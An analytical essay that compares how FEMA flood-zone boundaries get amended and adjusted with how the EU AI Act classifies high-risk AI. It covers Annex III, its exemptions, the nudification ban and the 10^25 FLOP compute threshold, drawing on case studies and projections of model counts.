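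FEMA approves most requests to remove a property from a flood zone. In 2014 it reported approving 89 percent of the roughly 30,000 map amendments requested each year, a figure Pralle cites. Pralle told the Associated Press in 2025 that the rate was about 90 percent. Tellman also puts it at almost 90 percent and counts more than 420,000 exemptions since 1985. That total averages roughly 10,000 a year, whereas the 2014 figures imply about 26,700. Either requests were much rarer in the early decades, or the two figures measure different things.

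A high approval rate might mean that FEMA is lenient, or that owners drop weak cases before filing. Owners usually have to hire a surveyor first, and those who learn that their house stands below the flood level have no reason to file. To judge how strict FEMA is, researchers would need to know how many owners paid for a survey and then didn't file.

### Camp Mystic, Livingston and New York City

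Camp Mystic is a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River in Texas. FEMA's 2011 map placed much of it in the high-risk zone. FEMA removed 15 buildings at the original site from the zone in 2013, and 15 more at Cypress Lake, a nearby second site, in 2019 and 2020 (Foley, Keller and Mustian, 2025, *Camp Mystic appealed to remove buildings from FEMA's 100-year flood map*). Before dawn on July 4, 2025, the river flooded the camp, killing 27 campers and counsellors and the camp's owner.

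The evidence doesn't establish that the removals caused the deaths. According to NPR's *Camp Mystic asked to remove buildings from government flood maps despite risk* (2025), it was unclear from FEMA's records which buildings the camp had asked to remove, but at least four cabins for younger girls stood in the floodway, the part of the zone where FEMA expects the deepest and fastest water. Cypress Lake suffered less damage than the original site. The flood was also far larger than the 1 percent flood, and Chris Steubing, who heads an association of Texas floodplain managers, thinks buildings two or three feet higher might still have been swept away.

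The Texas Legislature's *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) instead emphasized the camp's failures, concluding that it had no written emergency plans that met state requirements and failed to evacuate in time "despite ample opportunity to do so". With proper plans and training, campers would have had time to walk to high ground, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald about the report.

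The removals did affect the rules that applied to the camp, because taking a building off the map can end the requirements to insure it against floods and build it to withstand them. Pralle, who reviewed the amendments for the Associated Press, found that some of the exempted properties were within two feet of the flood level by the camp's own revised calculations, which left almost no margin for error.

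Texas then stopped camps from avoiding floodplain rules by having FEMA remove their land from the flood zone. The campground rules in the Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code* (2025), which took effect on September 5, 2025, define a floodplain to include any area that FEMA has removed by a letter of map amendment or a letter based on fill. The Texas Legislature's *Heaven's 27 Camp Safety Act* uses the same definition for youth camps. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Signs Texas Summer Camp Safety Bills Into Law*, the state can no longer license a youth camp with cabins in a floodplain, with limited exceptions.

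That change added duties and came only two months after the flood. Camp owners still objected to the cost. *Texas kids' camps must remove cabins from floodplains* (The Texas Tribune, 2025) reports that three of the 13 camps on the Guadalupe with buildings in the floodplain told legislators that rebuilding would put their futures at financial risk. Their objections failed at a time when the rule's benefits were easy to see.

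Residents of Livingston, Montana, built a levee along the Yellowstone River in the 1930s and strengthened it over the years, but the Army Corps of Engineers had never certified it. When the Corps studied the river for FEMA's new map, it therefore treated the levee as if it did not exist, and the map put hundreds of homes in the high-risk zone. Both of Montana's senators wrote to FEMA on the city's behalf. The city hired a contractor to draw another map, which cost $270,000 and made the floodplain 95 percent smaller, according to High Country News' *Rising rivers don’t necessarily follow the lines on a map*. FEMA adopted the contractor's map in 2011.

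The smaller zone left out farmland that the city had recently annexed, including the planned site of a new hospital. The hospital went up there despite objections from some residents. When the Yellowstone flooded in June 2022, the hospital building stayed dry, but water covered its driveway, and staff moved eight patients to another town, as Yellowstone Public Radio's *Livingston HealthCare patients and staff are safe after being evacuated amid flooding* (2022) reports. Elsewhere in the city, the flood made Celeste Mascari's house unlivable. The house was outside the high-risk zone, and Mascari had no flood insurance.

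Neither side of the original dispute was plainly wrong. A standing levee holds back some water, so ignoring it will often overstate the risk. But nobody had shown that this one would hold in a large flood, and an owner who relies on it has no protection if it fails. The 2022 flood doesn't settle the dispute, because a large enough flood will reach land that a correct map leaves out of the zone.

Livingston's planning director told High Country News that the small floodplain had brought investment in properties "that wasn't going to happen otherwise". That investment gives more people a reason to defend the boundary when the map is next redrawn. Montana DNRC's *Upper Yellowstone* says officials began work on new maps in September 2022. Almost three years later, the City of Livingston's *Livingston Risk MAP update* (2025) gave only early results and repeated that the levee would need certification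 before a map could show a lower risk.

New York City's appeal is the clearest example among the three appeals of correcting technical errors. The city's flood maps dated from 1983, with small updates in 2007, and FEMA was already working on new ones when Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012. Half the buildings Sandy's floods affected were outside the mapped zones. FEMA's preliminary map of January 2015 put 35,000 more homes and other buildings in the highest-risk areas.

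The city appealed that June. In a 180-page report, it contended that FEMA had set flood levels up to two and a half feet too high and had wrongly included 26,500 buildings and 170,000 people in the flood zone, according to E&E News' *New York City, a climate change leader, challenges enlarged flood maps*. In October 2016 FEMA agreed to revise the map and announced that it would pay for the work (FEMA, 2016).

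In the meantime, insurance rates were still based on the older maps, which saved coastal households tens of millions of dollars a year. *FEMA and NYC Revise Flood Maps* (Funes, 2016) reported that officials expected the new maps to take three to four years. Even if all the city's corrections were right, the appeal kept many owners under a map that everyone agreed was out of date.

The city kept the larger zone from the 2015 preliminary map for its building code and zoning. That zone contains 72,000 buildings and 400,000 residents, according to New York City. The plan was for one map to show present risk for insurance and another to account for rising seas in planning and construction. This gives some support to Pralle's argument, because city leaders accepted a larger zone once it no longer raised premiums for people already living there. However, the people who will pay for stricter construction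 are also harder to identify and less likely to protest.

### How Congress raised premiums and then retreated

Congress has faced the same pressure over the whole program. The Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act of July 2012 aimed to bring premiums closer to actual risk. It began to phase out discounts for many older buildings and planned to end "grandfathering", which let owners keep a cheaper rate after a new map raised their risk rating. Without grandfathering, many owners would have paid much more after a map change than they did under the old rules.

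After protests from homeowners and their representatives, Congress retreated from its earlier changes in less than two years. The Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act, passed in March 2014, restored grandfathering, slowed the loss of discounts and capped most yearly increases for an individual policy at 18 percent.

Slower premium increases can make a new map easier to accept, so the 2014 law may have helped some maps get adopted. But it also kept premiums lower than the real risk warranted for longer. The notices that the two laws require FEMA to send to Congress give members more warning of a map that voters may ask them to oppose.

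### Correct removals can still leave the zone too small

An approved removal is not proof of influence, because many removals are justified. FEMA says the limited scale of its maps can put a building in the flood zone by accident, and an owner with a precise survey may know the height of the land better than FEMA does. Tellman, who criticizes the system, writes that the changes are usually justified, for example by new elevation data or a major new levee.

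However, owners and towns mostly pay to find errors that cost them money. Suppose FEMA wrongly places 100 houses inside a flood zone and wrongly leaves another 100 outside it. The owners of 80 houses wrongly placed inside pay for surveys and get their houses removed, while nobody pays to have a house added. The map now has 120 errors instead of 200. But the number of houses in the zone, which was right before, is now 80 too low, even though every removal was correct and no official gave in to pressure.

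Under the EU AI Act, a company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can similarly try to show that the model does not belong in the strictest class. The company has an obvious reason to pay for that evidence, but much less reason to pay for evidence that one of its smaller models should face the same duties.

Tellman's research group is testing whether areas removed from FEMA's flood zones are safer, by building a history of changes to the zones and comparing it with satellite records of floods. A single flood won't prove much, because a house outside the zone can still have a yearly flood risk just under 1 percent. But among 10,000 correctly removed buildings, no more than about 100 a year should flood on average. A much higher number over many years would show that FEMA had approved removals it should have refused. Researchers would have to leave out flooding from heavy rain,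 which FEMA's maps don't generally cover.

That test could find mistakes but not their causes. The engineering documents may reveal more. Tellman describes an application for a former golf course in Houston that showed a channel carrying water uphill. The site later became a housing development, which flooded during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The uphill channel is better evidence of a bad approval than the flood is, because Harvey flooded many places outside the mapped zones.

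Surveyed heights from many applications could help show whether engineers adjust their results to get approval. Among buildings on natural ground, heights should spread fairly evenly above and below the flood level, so an unusual number just above it might be a sign of adjustment. Researchers would also need surveys from owners who never applied. The test wouldn't work for land raised with fill, because an owner has a good reason to stop adding fill as soon as the land is high enough.

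Researchers could test for political pressure by checking whether requests to FEMA with similar technical evidence did better when a member of Congress supported them. They would need the rejected requests as well as the approved ones, and a record of which had that support. The effect of money would be easier to test, because FEMA could offer free surveys to randomly chosen owners in rich and poor neighbourhoods. If both groups then won removals at similar rates, the cost of asking would explain much of the current gap between them.

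## Does a list of high-risk uses miss new kinds of AI?

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses classifies AI systems by the purpose their makers intend, so a new kind of system can be hazardous and still not be subject to the strictest duties because its purpose isn't on the list.

The list, Annex III of the Act, covers stand-alone software in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A separate annex covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

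Each of these areas contains specific uses, and a system that belongs to an area but matches none of its uses isn't subject to high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive and give examples of what it includes and excludes. Software that scores a person's creditworthiness is on the list, but software that scores only companies isn't. A call-centre system that detects anger in a customer's voice counts as emotion recognition, while a car system that detects its driver falling asleep doesn't, because fatigue is a physical state.

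The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission had to publish them by February 2, 2026, as datalawgy noted in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), but it didn't release the draft until May 19. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

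### Intended purpose and the exemption

Classification starts with a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider (usually the company that develops and sells the system) describes in its instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents. Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, even if the provider could have foreseen it. Human supervision doesn't affect classification at this stage, so software that ranks CVs for hiring is on the list even if a manager checks every ranking.

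Providers classify their own systems, and national authorities supervise them. A system's classification therefore depends in large part on the company's own documents, whereas FEMA's engineers assess flood zones. The European Commission has tried to stop companies from exploiting this. Under its draft, a company can't avoid the high-risk category by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising promotes them.

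Under Article 6(3), a provider can also exempt a system that does match a listed use if the system does one of four limited jobs. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level. It may prepare for a decision, for instance by finding the legal provisions that bear on a benefits claim. It may improve work a person has already finished. Or it may look for odd patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking, as long as it doesn't replace the original judgement without proper human review. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

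The exemption resembles the letters that remove individual buildings from a flood zone, except that FEMA has to approve those letters. An AI provider assesses its own system, keeps the assessment on file and registers the system in an EU database. Researchers may one day be able to count the exemptions in that database, but they won't have an approval rate to study because providers don't need approval.

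### What the Commission can add, and what needs a new law

*Article 7* of the AI Act lets the Commission add a use to the list by delegated act only if the systems are intended for one of the eight existing areas and the risk of harm is at least as great as for the uses already listed. The criteria for judging that risk include how widely people use the systems, what data they process, how far they act on their own, and how much harm they have done or could do.

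For example, the list includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance. Both arguably belong to the area of essential services, so the Commission could add car insurance if it found the risk comparable.

The Commission can also remove a use if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. Additions and removals take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either of them can extend that period by another three months.

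Adding a ninth area of high-risk uses or changing the Act's separate list of banned practices, in Article 5, requires a new law. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must review the banned practices and the high-risk uses every year, but it has until August 2, 2028 to report on whether the Act needs new areas, and must then do so every four years.

It's unclear whether the Commission can yet use its power to add uses to the list. The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed most of the chapter that contains Article 7, and one online edition of the Act gives December 2, 2027 as the date the article starts to apply. But another article grants the Commission the power for five years from August 1, 2024. If the later date is right, the first new use could join the list around March 2028, after the usual three-month wait. That would be almost seven years after the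 Commission proposed the Act.

### The late chapter on general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. This large gap in the list became hard to ignore when OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | The Council approves its negotiating position |
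| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its amendments |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal |
| July 12, 2024 | The EU publishes the Act, with a chapter on general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2025 | The chapter begins to apply |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of the chapter begins, including fines |

Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares the Commission's proposal with the later positions of the Council and Parliament. The Council began drafting provisions on general-purpose AI about a year before ChatGPT appeared, so some negotiators had already seen the problem. Its version would have applied certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to a listed use, leaving the details to a later measure. The final Act instead gives general-purpose models their own chapter, which includes the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

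The chapter began to apply four years and three months after the proposal, and two years and eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The Commission could not fine a company for breaking the rules until a year later.

Lawmakers were still writing the Act when ChatGPT came out, and they agreed on a new chapter about a year later. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in 2025, the EU would have had to amend a finished law. The case is therefore good evidence that the original categories were incomplete, but weaker evidence about how quickly lawmakers can fix a list once it is in force.

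### Nudification apps

The ban on nudification apps is a better test of how well the AI Act can be repaired. These apps are years older than the Act. In June 2019 Motherboard, a technology news site, reported on DeepNude, an app that made fake nudes from pictures of women. Its maker withdrew it within days, but similar apps followed. In September 2023, while negotiators were still working on the Act, police in Almendralejo, Spain, were investigating fake nudes of local schoolgirls.

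Lawmakers knew about the harm when they signed the AI Act. A month earlier, in May 2024, Parliament and Council had adopted a directive that requires EU countries to make it a crime to share certain manipulated sexual images without consent. But that directive covers the people who share the images, not the apps.

The AI Act already banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. In its first yearly review of the Act's lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission examined whether those bans could cover apps that make fake nudes. It concluded that they couldn't, because the apps don't manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour; a victim may not even know that the app exists.

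Several groups raised the problem in a Commission consultation in June and July 2025. Pressure grew in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make large numbers of sexualized images of real people. The EU was already amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a set of simplification measures the Commission proposed in November 2025. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that included a ban on nudification apps, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release.

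Sources differ on when the amendment became law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing gives May 29, 2026 as the date the Council and Parliament adopted it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives June 16 for Parliament's final position, June 29 for the Council's decision and July 8 for the regulation. The amendment entered into force on July 27, and the ban began to apply on December 2.

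How long the whole process took depends on where the count starts.

| Starting point | Date | Time until the ban applied |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard's report on DeepNude | June 2019 | About 7 years and 5 months |
| The Almendralejo case | September 2023 | A little over 3 years |
| The Commission's consultation | June–July 2025 | 16 to 18 months |
| The date of the amending law | July 8, 2026 | Nearly 5 months |

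The Almendralejo case is probably the fairest place to start measuring the EU's delay, because it showed that children were already being harmed with easily available tools. The ban applied a little over three years later. Most of that time passed before anyone proposed a ban. Changing the law took only about eight months, from Parliament's March vote to the day the ban applied, and it helped that a suitable amendment was already under way. By comparison, a flood map revision typically takes three to five years even after FEMA has started it.

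The ban also differs from the high-risk list in how it treats purpose. Under the European Parliament and Council text, a provider may not sell a system intended to make such images. Nor may it sell a system that can readily make them, if that result is foreseeable and the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the rule without ever mentioning nudity. A ban based only on intended purpose would have left out general tools such as Grok.

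### What the first yearly review found

The yearly review is supposed to find such gaps early. The first one came out on May 20, 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. By then negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the nudification ban, so the review identified this gap too late to influence the deal.

The Commission relied partly on the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a database drawn mostly from news reports. The Commission sorted 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the AI Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU laws. About 30 percent, or roughly 1,100, seemed relevant enough to the high-risk list or the banned practices to need a closer look.

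About a third of those 1,100 incidents belonged to one of the eight high-risk areas. Many matched a listed use, but the European Commission found a "considerable number" that did not clearly match one. A large share of these involved political disinformation, often with faked videos or images. Political disinformation belongs to the area of democratic processes, but in that area the list covers only AI intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. Other laws already deal with some of the risks.

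These figures can't show how much harm the list misses. The database covers the whole world, its entries are unverified and often too short to classify, and the Commission didn't publish exact counts for most categories. If the Commission published exact counts every year, using the same method, researchers could track the share of harm outside the list.

The consultation is also hard to interpret. It drew 547 responses, and around 20 percent of respondents suggested adding to the high-risk list or questioned whether it needed new areas. The Commission reported that a substantial number considered the list adequate, but it counted everyone who left the question blank as holding that view, including anyone who answered only the questions about technical standards.

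Many EU governments told the Commission that it was too early to change the list because the high-risk rules didn't yet apply. It is reasonable to wait until they apply before judging how well they work in practice. But that timing is a less convincing reason not to look for missing uses, since a harmful product that isn't on the list can spread before the rules take effect.

### Agents, companions and general chatbots

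Three newer kinds of AI show where the list is clear and where it isn't. The first is the AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. The second is the companion chatbot, designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. The third is a general chatbot that somebody uses for a listed purpose, such as hiring.

| System | Position under the high-risk list |
|---|---|
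| Agent sold for screening job applicants | Inside |
| General agent that performs a listed task along the way | Disputed |
| Companion chatbot that works only with text | Outside |
| Companion chatbot that infers emotions from voice or face | Inside |
| General chatbot offered for almost any task | Inside under the Commission's draft, but open to dispute |
| General chatbot used for hiring against its provider's clear instructions | Outside as sold, but the user may take on a provider's duties |

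Under the European Commission's draft, a company can't keep an agent off the list by splitting it into parts. Suppose one component collects CVs, another summarizes them and a third recommends whom to interview. The first might qualify for an exemption on its own, but the draft treats the three as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. This rule applies only if someone intended that purpose.

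A general agent is harder to classify. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to clear an inbox, and the agent finds job applications and ranks them. The owner didn't ask for a hiring tool, and the provider may not have advertised one. Whether the system is high-risk would then depend on how broadly the provider described it.

The list can treat similar companion chatbots differently. It includes emotion recognition only if a system uses biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A companion that infers sadness from a user's voice is therefore on the list, while one that infers it from typed messages is not. But the worst reported harms don't depend on biometric data. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) describes reports of chatbots that exposed children to sexualized conversations or encouraged self-harm or suicide.

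The Act still covers some of this. It bans AI that manipulates people in seriously harmful ways and requires providers to tell users they are talking to a machine. Other EU laws on online platforms and personal data may also apply. But BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report for a European consumer group, found gaps in EU law after testing Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI.

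Therapy chatbots raise much the same problem. One marketed as a treatment for depression would probably count as a medical device and face strict rules, but a similar product marketed for wellbeing might not. The European Commission found that most wellbeing chatbots match no listed use and decided to monitor them. *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026) criticizes that decision and points out that such products have already caused documented deaths in Europe.

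Adding AI companions to the list may take a new law, because none of the eight areas clearly covers friendship or emotional support. The Commission might argue that a therapy chatbot provides an essential service, but that argument would be harder to make for a virtual girlfriend.

The draft guidelines go furthest on general chatbots. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out the listed uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk. Read literally, this could cover many popular chatbots. It would considerably expand the list through guidance alone, and the Court of Justice could reject it.

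If the provider does rule out those uses clearly, responsibility may pass to the user. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. It isn't clear whether a recruiter who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot has changed its purpose in this sense, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this. If the recruiter has, a small firm could be responsible for a system it didn't build. The original provider wouldn't have to hand over technical documents, because the Act exempts providers who clearly said their system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

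### Are the categories too rigid?

In *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023), Claudio Novelli and colleagues argue that the Act's categories are static because they depend on broad fields of application, which can lead to wrong estimates of how large a risk is. For example, software that marks exams at one small school is high-risk, while a text-only companion with a million teenage users is not. Novelli and colleagues consider general-purpose AI an especially difficult case because its uses are varied and hard to predict.

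Novelli and colleagues would instead assess particular scenarios, using a method borrowed partly from research on climate risk. They would consider the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and how well people can respond. Flood experts draw similar distinctions between houses in the same zone.

Martin Ebers, a law professor, makes a related criticism in the 2024 paper *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Ebers supports regulating AI by risk but argues that parts of the Act don't really do so, partly because lawmakers fixed a closed set of risk categories in advance. Ebers also thinks the Act contains enough tools to correct this, including guidelines and delegated acts. That seems too hopeful for AI companions, since a delegated act can't create a new area.

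There is a good case for keeping a list anyway. A company can check it before building a product, whereas an assessment of each scenario might have to wait until the company knows who will use the product and how. Two regulators could also assess the same scenario differently. And a list spares most AI systems in the eight areas from duties they probably don't need.

A list of purposes can also cover new techniques. Annex III doesn't mention large language models, but a hiring tool built on one is just as high-risk as a tool built on older statistical methods. The Commission's draft places a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood under the entry on emotion recognition, though the list doesn't mention watches.

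So the claim that the list is static is only partly right. The list works well when developers find a new way to do something already on it. It works much less well when the purpose is new, as with AI companions, or when a system has no particular purpose, as with general-purpose models. The problem with general-purpose models is likely to grow if more people use general chatbots and agents instead of specialized software.

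### A list that doesn't apply yet

The duties attached to the high-risk list were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved that date to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The list will take effect more than three years after the EU published it and about six and a half years after the Commission proposed it.

Lawmakers said they delayed the high-risk duties because many national authorities weren't ready and the technical standards that explain how to comply weren't finished. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published only one of the high-risk standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing.

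However, the delay also postpones the evidence that governments say they need before they change the list. If they wait for at least a year of experience with the high-risk rules, they won't have that evidence until the end of 2028.

The Digital Omnibus is mixed evidence that duties are harder to add than to remove. It postponed the high-risk duties and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which keeps some systems out of the high-risk class. But it also banned nudification AI and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Few people will defend either product in public, so the bans are little evidence of how lawmakers would treat a new duty on, say, companion chatbots or car insurance.

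Systems already on the market also get a concession, similar to the grandfathering of old flood insurance rates. Under the European Parliament and Council text, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 has no such deadline and could remain exempt well into the 2030s. Few companies leave their software unchanged for that long, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as a significant change.

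## What does a compute threshold catch as training changes?

A compute threshold applies regardless of what a model is for, so it can cover a general chatbot or an agent whose uses nobody foresaw. Its usefulness depends on how closely the amount of computation used in training matches what the finished model can do. Developers keep changing that relationship, which gives lawmakers reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it.

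### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators would prefer to measure a model's danger directly, but they can't test it before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for using training compute instead. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and across 231 language models, larger training runs were associated with better text prediction. Developers can estimate how much compute they will use before training starts. Outsiders can check the amount because cloud companies record how many chips each customer used and for how long. Compute also costs money, so the regulatory duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them.

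There are two ways to count the operations. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

The other starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters used.

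Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak, a typical figure, the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate it would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 18 days and reach the model's estimated total of 3.8 × 10^25 in about 67 days. Developers plan their use of that many chips for two months in advance. Erben and colleagues think a company will typically know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the threshold.

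The two methods' results differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average and sometimes by 2. That is a small error when the legal thresholds are powers of ten, but it could matter to a company whose model is close to a threshold.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a detailed case for compute thresholds in 2024. They saw training compute as a first filter, an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look before anyone can test them. They thought the safety measures a developer must take should be determined by tests of the model itself, not by compute alone. If regulators use the threshold this way, the developer of a harmless model that crosses it has to do some extra testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious failure, because the filter gives nobody a reason to examine that model.

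Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds the same year, calling them shortsighted and predicting that they would fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Small models had begun to outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Better data, fine-tuning and techniques applied after training could all improve a model while adding little to its compute count.

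### One line that should move both ways

A compute threshold meant to pick out the leading models has to rise as training runs grow. If the largest runs grow by a factor g each year, the threshold after t years should be its original value multiplied by g^t. If lawmakers instead want to cover every model that can do certain dangerous things, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, because the same ability needs less compute each year. With algorithmic efficiency improving by a factor e each year, it should be the original value divided by e^t after t years.

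This example uses a starting threshold of 10^25, with g = 4.5 and e = 3. These rates are illustrative, but both are close to published estimates.

| Years since the line was set | Line that keeps only the leading models | Line that keeps a fixed level of capability | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | About 180 |
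| 3 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | About 2,500 |

The European threshold is roughly three years old, counting from the political deal of December 2023. After three years at 10^25 FLOP, a threshold is about 91 times too low for the first aim and 27 times too high for the second. No revision can correct both errors, because any change that reduces one increases the other.

Flood maps don't have this difficulty. At any moment the 1 percent boundary has one correct position, even if engineers can't find it exactly. FEMA may be late in moving the boundary, but it knows what the boundary is supposed to mark. Lawmakers who want to update a compute threshold first have to decide what the threshold is supposed to mark.

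Erben and colleagues give two more reasons for raising the compute threshold, which the arithmetic doesn't include. A model that was risky when it was released may become less so once people have built defences against it. A regulator with limited staff can also examine only so many models properly.

### How fast the two rates are now

The growth of the largest training runs is the better documented of the two. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, uses a rate of 4.6-fold a year in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The largest known model of 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, five times the European threshold. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, or 46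 times the threshold.

Efficiency is harder to estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues, who studied open models and adjusted for falling hardware prices, estimated about 3 times a year.

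If g is between 4 and 5 and e is between 2.8 and 4, the ratio between the two lines after three years is between about 1,400 and 8,000. The gap is therefore very large under all the published estimates, although its size varies by a factor of nearly six.

A single yearly figure for efficiency may also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique barely improves efficiency at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements work this way, developers of small models gain less than the yearly figure suggests, and the lower line in the table falls somewhat too far.

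The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra and Denain analysed the figures for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that on a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

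Efficiency isn't necessarily improving seven times as fast, because loss falls both when methods improve and when a developer uses more compute, and the published losses don't separate the two. gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research within a few months. If so, the fast rate is partly a catch-up that will end when the backlog runs out. The data also cover only one company and include fewer than ten months after the change.

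If part of the acceleration comes from better methods, the lower line would change quickly. One year with e at 6 instead of 3 would halve it.

### How many models cross the line

Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates, the last in August 2026. Including uncertainty, their estimates range from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide for a regulator to plan its staffing, since it could need anything from one team to a whole agency.

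Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reached a narrower range by starting from the total supply of compute. They projected the world's supply of compute for AI, estimated the share that goes into training, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest one. Because developers put so much compute into models near the frontier, many other models soon cross a fixed threshold too as the largest training runs grow.

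Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. It lists another 22 that probably fall below the threshold but that it can't rule out. The newest models it names are from mid-2025, so the number must be higher by now.

| Forecast or count | Line | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 uncertain |
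| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Epoch AI, projection | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30, or 10 to 80 in its other scenarios |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, projection | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235, or 61 to 528 in its other scenarios |

The count for mid-2025 is close to the bottom of the Joint Research Centre range. It also fits Kumar and Manning's starting point of about 30 models in April 2025, but they took that number from Epoch AI. All of these forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement on rapid growth is weaker evidence than if they used separate data.

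None of these numbers is a count of the models in the AI Act's strictest class. Models offered only in China don't belong in that class, and three of the 33 are video generators, which may not be general-purpose models under the Act. But Epoch AI counts a base model once, however many versions other companies build on it, and Kumar and Manning note that some of those companies could have duties of their own.

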